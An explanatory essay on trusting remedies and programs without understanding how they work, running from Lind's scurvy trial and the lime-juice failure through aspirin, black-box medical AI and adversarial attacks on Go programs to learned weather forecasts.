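On 20 May 1747, James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, began comparing six treatments for scurvy. Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and ‘Dead Men’s Cloaths’*, worked out from the captain's log that the ship was then in the Bay of Biscay, about eight weeks out of port. Lind chose twelve men with scurvy whose cases were "as similar as I could have them". He lodged them together, fed them the same meals and gave each treatment to two men. One pair got cider, and others got dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, or a paste of garlic,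 mustard seed, radish root and myrrh. The last pair got two oranges and a lemon each day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of these two men was fit for duty, and the other soon recovered enough to nurse the rest.

Because the men shared their quarters and basic diet, neither could explain why two of them recovered so much faster. But Lind did not say how he decided who got which treatment, and two men per treatment is very few. If he had assigned the men at random and none of the treatments worked, the two who recovered best would still have been on the same treatment in one trial out of eleven. The ship's records also list almost nobody as sick during the voyage, and Milne reports that some historians have therefore suspected Lind of inventing the trial. Sutton's explanation for the records is that the navy did not count scurvy as sickness.

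### A false theory and a successful remedy

Lind's report of the trial fills four pages of a 450-page book, published in 1753, and Milne finds no clear statement anywhere in the book that citrus juice cures scurvy. Lind believed that the disease came from faulty digestion, made worse by foul air and lack of exercise. He had tested fresh fruit, but he knew it would not keep on a long voyage, so he recommended a concentrate called "rob", which he had not tested. He made rob by heating the juice for hours in nearly boiling water, which destroyed much of the vitamin.

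Meanwhile David Macbride, an Irish doctor, promoted wort, an infusion of malt, as a cure, on the theory that scurvy was a form of putrefaction. Wort was cheap, and the malt was easy to store. Captain James Cook carried it on his voyages, lost almost nobody to scurvy and praised it to the Royal Society in 1776. His crews had also eaten fresh vegetables whenever they could, and Tröhler credits the vegetables and Cook's leadership with keeping the men healthy. During the American War of Independence, the navy issued wort, sauerkraut and soup, and rejected the rob as expensive and ineffective. The navy was right about the rob, but it could infer very little about fresh juice from the failure of heated juice.

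In 1793, a fleet sailing to Madras carried lemon juice preserved with alcohol, on the advice of the naval physician Gilbert Blane. The fleet arrived free of scurvy after nineteen weeks without entering a port. Blane then joined the navy's medical board and persuaded the Admiralty to issue lemon juice generously from 1795. During Lind's first two years at Haslar, a naval hospital near Portsmouth, 1,146 of his 5,743 patients had scurvy. In the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars, the navy sent the hospital only two scurvy cases.

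Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises a study by Brian Vale, who thought the decisions of admirals at sea mattered more than Lind's work and blamed part of the delay on a shortage of juice.

### From lemons to limes

In the second half of the nineteenth century, the navy replaced lemons with limes from the West Indies. People had long called lemon juice "lime juice", and both fruits were sour, so the change looked harmless. Harriette Chick and her colleagues compared the two juices in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. A monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily ration of fresh lime juice and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. Preserved lime juice, the kind ships carried, was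 useless in their tests.

The navy did not discover this for decades, because its voyages no longer seriously tested the juice. Armston-Sheret (2024), in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*, points out that steam power had shortened many voyages and that sailors' diets had improved. Scurvy also develops slowly, and Chick and her colleagues noted that clear symptoms may appear only after four to eight months on a poor diet. A well-fed sailor on a two-month voyage would stay healthy with lemon juice, lime juice or neither, so his good health was no evidence that the ration worked.

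Arctic expeditions still had to live on stored food for years. The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed almost free of scurvy for two very hard years. The crews of the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, which sailed in 1875 with lime juice, were suffering badly from it by the end of their first Arctic winter. People at the time had other explanations, though the comparison seems decisive now. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 notice of a book by the *Investigator*'s surgeon, Alexander Armstrong, attributed the crew's good health to measures such as dry decks, clean bilges, warm clothing, sea-bathing and cheerfulness.

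Without knowing the active ingredient, nobody could say which features of the original remedy mattered. The navy could change the fruit, and its suppliers could boil the juice or store it longer, and each change seemed minor. The original remedy worked, but only with lemon juice prepared in certain ways.

### Tainted meat

After the failure of 1875, some doctors began to doubt that lime juice prevented scurvy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in the journal *The Hospital*, asked whether it was "a mere fetich". The article had good observations to draw on. The Norwegian explorers Fridtjof Nansen and Hjalmar Johansen had lived through an Arctic winter on walrus and bear meat, without vegetables or lime juice, and had not developed scurvy. The explorer Frederick Jackson had also seen no scurvy among people who ate fresh reindeer. Jackson and the physician Vaughan Harley concluded that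 decaying food caused scurvy by poisoning people, and that fresh meat was safe because it was untainted.

They tested the idea on monkeys. Animals that ate meat from a freshly opened tin did not get scurvy, while those that ate meat from a tin opened days earlier developed what looked like scurvy. Another group, which ate the stale meat with an apple or a banana every day, also fell ill, but less severely. According to the journal, these experiments strongly supported the poisoning theory. But the benefit of the fruit could have suggested another explanation.

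The theory influenced Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–04. According to Armston-Sheret, an inspector rejected 165 of 450 cases of tinned food from one supplier. In Antarctica the ship's two doctors checked every tin before the cook served it, but scurvy still broke out in 1902. One of the doctors, Edward Wilson, suspected damp, so the crew scrubbed the ship, disinfected the hold and aired the bedding, but found nothing badly wrong. The other, Reginald Koettlitz, blamed tainted meat and advised everyone to eat fresh seal. He was wrong about the cause, but his advice was good because fresh seal contains vitamin C.

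Koettlitz's advice shows that a false theory can lead to a useful treatment. But Macbride's theory helped keep lemon juice out of the navy's rations, and the theory of tainted meat led people to treat tinned meat that passed tests for decay as safe, even though it could still contain too little vitamin C. In both cases, people confident in an explanation gave less weight to a remedy that had worked before anyone could explain it.

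### Guinea pigs and vitamin C

*Experimental Studies Relating to Ship-Beri-Beri and Scurvy*, published in 1907, describes how Holst and Frolich produced scurvy in animals by accident. They were studying beri-beri, another disease of sailors, by feeding animals on single foods such as grain or bread. Pigeons on these diets did not get scurvy, but guinea pigs did. Guinea pigs, like humans but unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C. Of 65 guinea pigs that ate only grain or bread, 51 had bleeding in their muscles or under the skin, and many had loose teeth and fragile bones. They died after about 30 days on average.

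Holst and Frolich then checked rival explanations. Starved guinea pigs died without the typical signs of scurvy, so lack of food was not the cause. Guinea pigs that ate only cabbage or fresh potatoes did not develop scurvy either, although those fed dried potatoes did. When they added fresh apples, potatoes, cabbage or lemon juice to the grain or bread, most of the signs disappeared. Adding chalk to neutralise acids had no effect, which counted against a theory that scurvy was acid poisoning.

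They also tested the effect of heating by feeding nine guinea pigs wheat bread and cabbage. Three ate the cabbage raw and three ate it after half an hour at 100 °C, and none of these six showed signs of scurvy. The other three ate cabbage that had been heated at 110 °C for half an hour. All three developed scurvy, though they lived longer than animals that got no cabbage. An experimenter could now learn in a few months whether a way of preserving food was safe, without sending a crew to the Arctic.

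Chemists took longer to find the substance that prevents scurvy. Frederick Gowland Hopkins published his experiments on "accessory food factors", later called vitamins, in 1912. *Scurvy*, a German-language history of the disease, reports that Arthur Harden and Sylvester Zilva removed the citric acid from lemon juice in 1918 and found that the juice still worked against scurvy, so sourness did not indicate a juice's strength. In 1928 Albert Szent-Györgyi described sugar-like crystals from adrenal glands, not yet knowing that they were the vitamin. In 1932, as *Vitamin C fortification* recounts, Charles King and W. A. Waugh obtained the same crystals from lemon juice. According to *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (2011), some people did not accept until then that a missing vitamin caused scurvy.

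Chick and her colleagues used a quick test on animals to show that limes were weaker than lemons against scurvy, fourteen years before anyone isolated vitamin C. People needed either an explanation or a good test of the new version to make a substitution safely, and the Victorian navy had neither. Once chemists had identified vitamin C, they could measure it directly in any food and predict which diets would fail to prevent scurvy.

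### Aspirin and modafinil

Aspirin had a similar gap between use and explanation, though without such a disaster. A chemist at the German company Bayer made it in a pure form in 1897, and the company began selling it in 1899. Writers give different dates for the explanation because it came in stages:

- In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation.
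- In 1975 other researchers found that aspirin does this by attaching a small chemical group to the enzyme that makes them.
- In 1995 crystallographers published the structure of the altered enzyme and could see how the attached group blocks the channel to its active site. Zittrain counts this as the explanation.

The explanation was useful. Blood platelets cannot replace the enzyme once aspirin has disabled it, so a small daily dose reduces clotting for as long as the platelets live. Drug companies also used the discovery that the enzyme has two forms to design painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach. One of them, rofecoxib, relieved pain, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Its designers knew far more about how it worked than Bayer knew about aspirin in 1899, but they still needed a trial to reveal the danger.

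Modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake, was approved in the United States in December 1998. Its label has included the sentence "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Researchers have since found that it raises levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but this only partly explains how it works. Doctors know that modafinil can make hormonal contraceptives less effective because it speeds up the liver's breakdown of the hormones. They can therefore predict an interaction that matters for safety without knowing how the drug produces its intended effect.

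### What a randomised trial establishes

Regulators approve drugs like modafinil mainly on the evidence of randomised trials, in which experimenters randomly assign patients to get the treatment or to get a placebo or the usual care. Lind tried to make his patients alike in the ways he could see, but random assignment tends to balance the groups in age, severity of illness and everything else, including causes that nobody has thought of. If one group then does better by more than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment is the likely reason.

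The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, gave either aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Over five weeks, 9.4 per cent of the aspirin group died of heart attacks, strokes or related causes, against 11.8 per cent of the placebo group. Aspirin prevented about one death for every 42 patients treated. This evidence that aspirin works would have been just as strong if Vane had never studied prostaglandins.

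But a trial's average result does not show which patients benefit. To make this point, the investigators divided their patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra and very helpful for everyone else. Readers dismiss this result as chance because they don't believe star signs affect how aspirin works. A similar difference between men and women would be harder to dismiss. Doctors would have to ask whether anything known about the drug made the difference plausible, which is why explanation is useful even after a successful trial.

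Trials also miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including even one such injury. Trials often exclude pregnant women, frail patients or people who take several other drugs. Many also end before slow effects appear, as a three-month trial of lime juice might have done.

Parents had given aspirin to children with fevers for decades before American researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the liver and brain that follows infections such as flu and chickenpox. Public warnings began in the early 1980s, even though researchers could not fully explain how aspirin contributed to the disease. Reported cases in the United States fell from 555 in the peak year to no more than 36 a year after 1986.

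### London's argument for opaque software

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this history to software in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Critics had argued that doctors should not rely on a program whose conclusions nobody can explain, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. London replied that doctors already rely on treatments without knowing how they work, and cited aspirin as well as lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades without being sure why it works. He added that theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a treatment helps. Where causal knowledge is poor, he prefers a carefully tested program to a less accurate one that people can explain. He would also limit the program to the task on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

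The history of scurvy supports both parts of this position. Lind's fruit, which he had tested in a trial, was a better medicine than the remedy Macbride had an explanation for. But the switch to limes shows how easily people can go beyond what has been tested without knowing it. That risk may be greater for software. Each aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, whereas a program's accuracy also depends on the patients, the equipment and the habits of the hospital. A company can also change the program in an update and keep its name, much as the navy kept the name "lime juice" when it changed the fruit.

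### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project that is the standard warning about relying on programs people cannot explain. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. They trained several kinds of program on past records. The most accurate was a neural network, a program whose behaviour is set by numbers adjusted automatically on examples. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it rated the patient who died as the higher risk about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

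Another program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors could explain this. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

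The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned. They decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and his colleagues later built a readable model that was nearly as accurate. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and for those with a history of heart disease or chest pain.

Testing the network on more of the same hospital records would not have revealed the problem, because its prediction about asthmatics was correct for those records. London's rule that a program should do only what people have validated it to do would forbid the dangerous use. The network could predict who would die under the usual care, but nobody had shown that it could decide who needed that care. A randomised trial of those decisions would have tested that. However, the trial could have exposed the error only through the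 deaths of asthmatics, and with few asthmatics enrolled it might have missed the error. Reading one rule was quicker and harmed nobody. The case does not refute London's argument, but it shows that a program has to be tested in its intended use, and that an explanation can be the quickest and safest way to find out what to test.

### Breast screening and colonoscopy

Swedish researchers have since run the kind of trial that London's argument supports. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In the usual way, two radiologists read each set of images. In the other, a commercial AI program scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the images with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

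Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists using the program did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group. Finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. Jessie Gommers and colleagues therefore reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 on cancers found between screenings, some of which the earlier screening had missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 18 per cent, which was within the limit the researchers had set in advance.

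The trial established this without anyone needing to explain the program's scores. But it covered only one AI system in one country's screening programme, and experienced radiologists still looked at every mammogram. A hospital that let the program dismiss low-risk images by itself would be relying on something the trial did not test.

People may also lose skill after using such a program for a while. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so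 differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. If doctors did lose skill, a trial that only compared examinations with and without the software would not reveal it, and could make the software look better as the doctors got worse.

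## Go and chess programs that outplay every human

A game program is easier to test than a medicine because every game has a result and the program can play thousands of games without harming anyone. By 2017, such tests had shown that the best programs could beat any human at Go, the East Asian board game. A few years later, researchers trained a program that regularly beat one of these top programs, even though it lost to amateurs. One of the researchers then learned to beat the top program without a computer's help.

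### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learn

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. There are about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any computer to examine.

DeepMind built AlphaGo from a search algorithm and two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind, a "policy network" selects the next move and a "value network" predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained the program on thousands of games between experts and then had it play against versions of itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports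 that it won 89 games to 11 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top player, in 2017. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn by repeating four steps:

1. The program plays against itself. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search uses these numbers to try out sequences of moves, and it usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
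3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates move closer to the results of the games.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The search adds one position at a time. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate for the lines tried after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that have a high probability or that the search has rarely tried. If c is 1 and N is 10,000, the second term is about 0.01 both for a move with a probability of 0.3 that the search has tried 3,000 times and for an untried move with a probability of only 0.0001. A long search therefore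 eventually tries some very unlikely moves, and it returns to them often if the lines that follow turn out well.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators at first assumed the move was a mistake, because players had long avoided such placements at that stage of a game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

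The search procedure explains how a program can play a move that people almost never play, but not what this particular stone was for. Someone with full access to AlphaGo could list the probabilities, the estimates and the thousands of lines it searched, and still be unable to tell a student when to play a similar move.

Winning the game did not prove that the move was good either. A game often has more than 200 moves, so a player can make a bad one and still win. AlphaGo won the fifth game too, but Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which built it, could not tell afterward whether one of its early moves was a mistake. He wrote that it "looked like a mistake" but might have been creative and effective (Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). To judge a single move by such a program, people usually consult a stronger program, which is also opaque.

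A long record of wins is good evidence of overall strength. Players measure strength with Elo ratings, which they calculate from results. No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, as Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A player who is *d* points ahead should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

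per game. With a lead of 1,285 points, the program should lose about one game in 1,600. But the formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. For Go programs this assumption turned out to be false.

### The ring

KataGo, a free program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, was the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent began by playing at random, and it trained against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use the numbers inside it.

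The first opponent exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this opponent steered KataGo into passing while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, after which the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second opponent against the corrected version, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training had taken. It also beat KataGo without the correction:

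| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The second opponent's wins all depend on the same error by KataGo. KataGo builds a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, and the opponent gradually surrounds the ring from outside. When the opponent fills the last empty point next to the ring, it captures the whole ring, which decides the game. A human player would see the danger in time to prevent this. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate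 often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

The opponent is otherwise a poor player that amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single scale of strength cannot represent these results.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the opponent's games and then used the pattern without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the ring against several other leading programs, so the fault is not only in KataGo's code.

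KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. This is probably because rings of this kind seldom form when both sides are trying to play well. Lime juice had similarly escaped a serious test on short voyages. KataGo had been tested on a very large range of positions, but they were the ones that good play leads to, and only an opponent trained to look elsewhere found where it failed.

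### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games started from positions in which a ring was already forming. This worked against the original opponent, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version when it searched 4,096 positions per move. The opponent still won with rings but built them slightly differently.

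In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs, beginning with more of the same training. One new opponent beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Another won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, though it did worse against deeper search. It exploited an unrelated error, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then cannot recover because of the rule against repeating a position. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training, but by May 2024 the researchers had an opponent that built bigger rings and won 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

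For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the opponents it had trained against, but the next opponent in the series won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the repaired KataGo, won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move.

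The third repair tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network builds up its analysis of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble following a ring all the way round. Tseng and colleagues trained a program of professional strength with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, but it also lost to rings. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games and fails on rings. Wang and colleagues had also compared KataGo's internal activity on positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activity differed mainly in a few places in one late layer, but the comparison did not show what the network computes there.

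None of the three repairs had withstood newly trained opponents by June 2024. People, however, understand this failure well. A player who knows about the trick can easily tell a novice how to avoid it, and the advice works for rings of any size or shape. KataGo trained on a great many examples and learned to handle rings like those, yet it still lost to slightly different ones. The repaired network apparently has nothing equivalent to the novice's explanation.

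### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Other researchers have tried to extract explanations from these programs. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network of grandmaster strength and found that human concepts match its early layers much better than its deeper ones. Such a program may therefore use ideas that human players lack.

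In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into lists of numbers called activations, with 16,384 in one of the layers the team studied. The team represented a concept as a list of weights, one per activation. To score a position for the concept, a computer multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers use related methods to study language models.

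To find a concept, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in some position and compared it with inferior lines from the same search. The computer then looked for weights **v** that satisfied

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every move t

where **z**⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and **z**⁻ₜ for those after t moves of an inferior one. In other words, the preferred line had to score at least as high on the concept all the way along. For concepts that a plan avoids, the inequality runs the other way. Among the possible solutions, the computer chose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs. This tends to set most weights to zero, so that the concept depends on only a few activations.

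The procedure yields many concepts, and most are either already known to chess players or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

- They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.
- They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
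- They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept's weights more accurately than patterns from human games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

About 17 in every 1,000 concepts survived the last two stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

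| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely in players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They had guarded against a similar problem with the student programs by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those programs improved less. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions in the same way. The sample was also very small,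 the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and nobody tested whether the gains lasted. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

One of the puzzles shows what an explanation of a move can look like. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then brought it back to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes the black king, so White can safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. A player who understands this knows which detail of the position matters and what would happen if it were different. The concept behind the puzzle is much less clear; the researchers could describe it only roughly and admitted that it was hard to see what its examples had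 in common.

### What Go players learned

Professional Go players have been studying with programs on their own for years. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, practises with KataGo every morning. In 2026 he beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth roughly one extra move (Lantz, *Go lives*). Three games are little evidence of how much people have learned from programs.

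In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move by comparing it with the best one the program KataGo could find. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

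Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, even though other moves had also improved by about 0.60 points. Beheim looked only at the first few moves of each game and found a much smaller change. The mix of openings shifted abruptly around 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level.

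According to *Computers and chess masters*, Korean players in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players who had access did. This comparison is better evidence than the timing alone that the programs caused the improvement.

Players may simply have memorised the programs' moves. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that professionals now train to reproduce these moves as closely as possible, even when the reasons for them remain mysterious. Lee Sedol dislikes this way of playing. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he says in a magazine article quoted on a computer-chess forum (towforce, 2026, *Article*).

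Shin and colleagues tested whether copying explained the improvement. When they removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had diverged from all earlier games by move 21. Players' replies also improved just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Copying therefore cannot account for all of the gain. However, players learned from KataGo and the study also used it to rate their moves, so some of the gain may reflect a shift towards its style.

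These results show that players can apply what they have learned to new positions, which is part of what an explanation makes possible, but not that they could state a reason for their moves. Long practice with a program could improve players' intuition without teaching them any principle, much as the students in the wheel experiment built faster wheels without getting better at predicting which wheel would win. Players can also test a program by changing a position and watching its estimate change, and they sometimes find a reason this way, like the one behind the bishop move. Professionals studied KataGo for years and learned a great deal from its good moves, but as far as anyone knows, this did not lead them to discover the ring, which causes one of its worst mistakes.

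## Weather forecasts from models that learned from past weather

Forecasters can check a forecast within days by comparing it with the weather that followed. Because neural networks did well in such comparisons, the European and American weather services began running them daily in 2025, alongside models built on the laws of physics. The networks are more accurate on most measures, although nobody can fully explain how they arrive at a forecast.

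### Two ways to forecast

A physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. For each box, a computer stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity. It uses the equations of motion and heat to work out how these values will change over the next few minutes, updates them and repeats. Thunderstorms and most clouds are too small for the grid, so modellers add approximate rules for their overall effect.

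A learned model does not solve these equations. Researchers usually train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). FourCastNet, the early learned model that Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained for *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, works like this:

1. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment in the past. This consists of 20 quantities at each of about a million points, or some 20 million numbers.
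2. It turns them into a prediction of the same quantities six hours later.
3. Training compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The years 1979 to 2015 provide about 54,000 examples, and training goes through them many times.
4. To make a forecast, a computer gives the trained network the current state of the atmosphere, then feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast.

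In symbols, each round computes

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. ECMWF's own learned models also run on their own predictions in this way, as Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

### Accuracy and cost

ECMWF put its first learned model, AIFS Single, into operation on 25 February 2025. On 1 July it added AIFS ENS, which produces a set of differing forecasts, called an ensemble, to show how uncertain the outlook is. It upgraded both models, along with its physical model, the IFS, on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, introduced three systems in December 2025: a single learned forecast, a learned ensemble and a hybrid that combines the learned ensemble with a physical one.

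Haiden and Chevallier compare ECMWF's learned and physical models in *Forecast performance 2025*, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues give the result for waves in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. The American figures are NOAA's own, as reported in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) and by TechSpot. "Medium range" means up to about ten days ahead.

| Service | Quantity | Lead time | Learned model compared with physical model |
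|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Most upper-air and surface quantities | Medium range | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| ECMWF | Precipitation | Medium range | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day |
| ECMWF | Wave height | Medium range | Errors about 10% lower |
| NOAA | Ensemble forecasts overall | Not specified | Useful for 18–24 hours longer |
| NOAA | Computing for one forecast | 16 days | 0.3% as much |

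For precipitation, a learned forecast six days ahead is about as good as a physical one five or five and a half days ahead. ECMWF's learned models also make fewer large errors in temperature two metres above the ground, especially in calm winter weather. They predict the positions of tropical cyclones much more accurately than the IFS but usually underestimate their strength.

NOAA's learned model finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes. The computing figure leaves out the energy used in training, TechSpot notes, but a weather service trains a model once and then runs it several times a day. ECMWF is testing a package, described in *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026), that lets public institutions run learned forecasts on machines like desktop computers.

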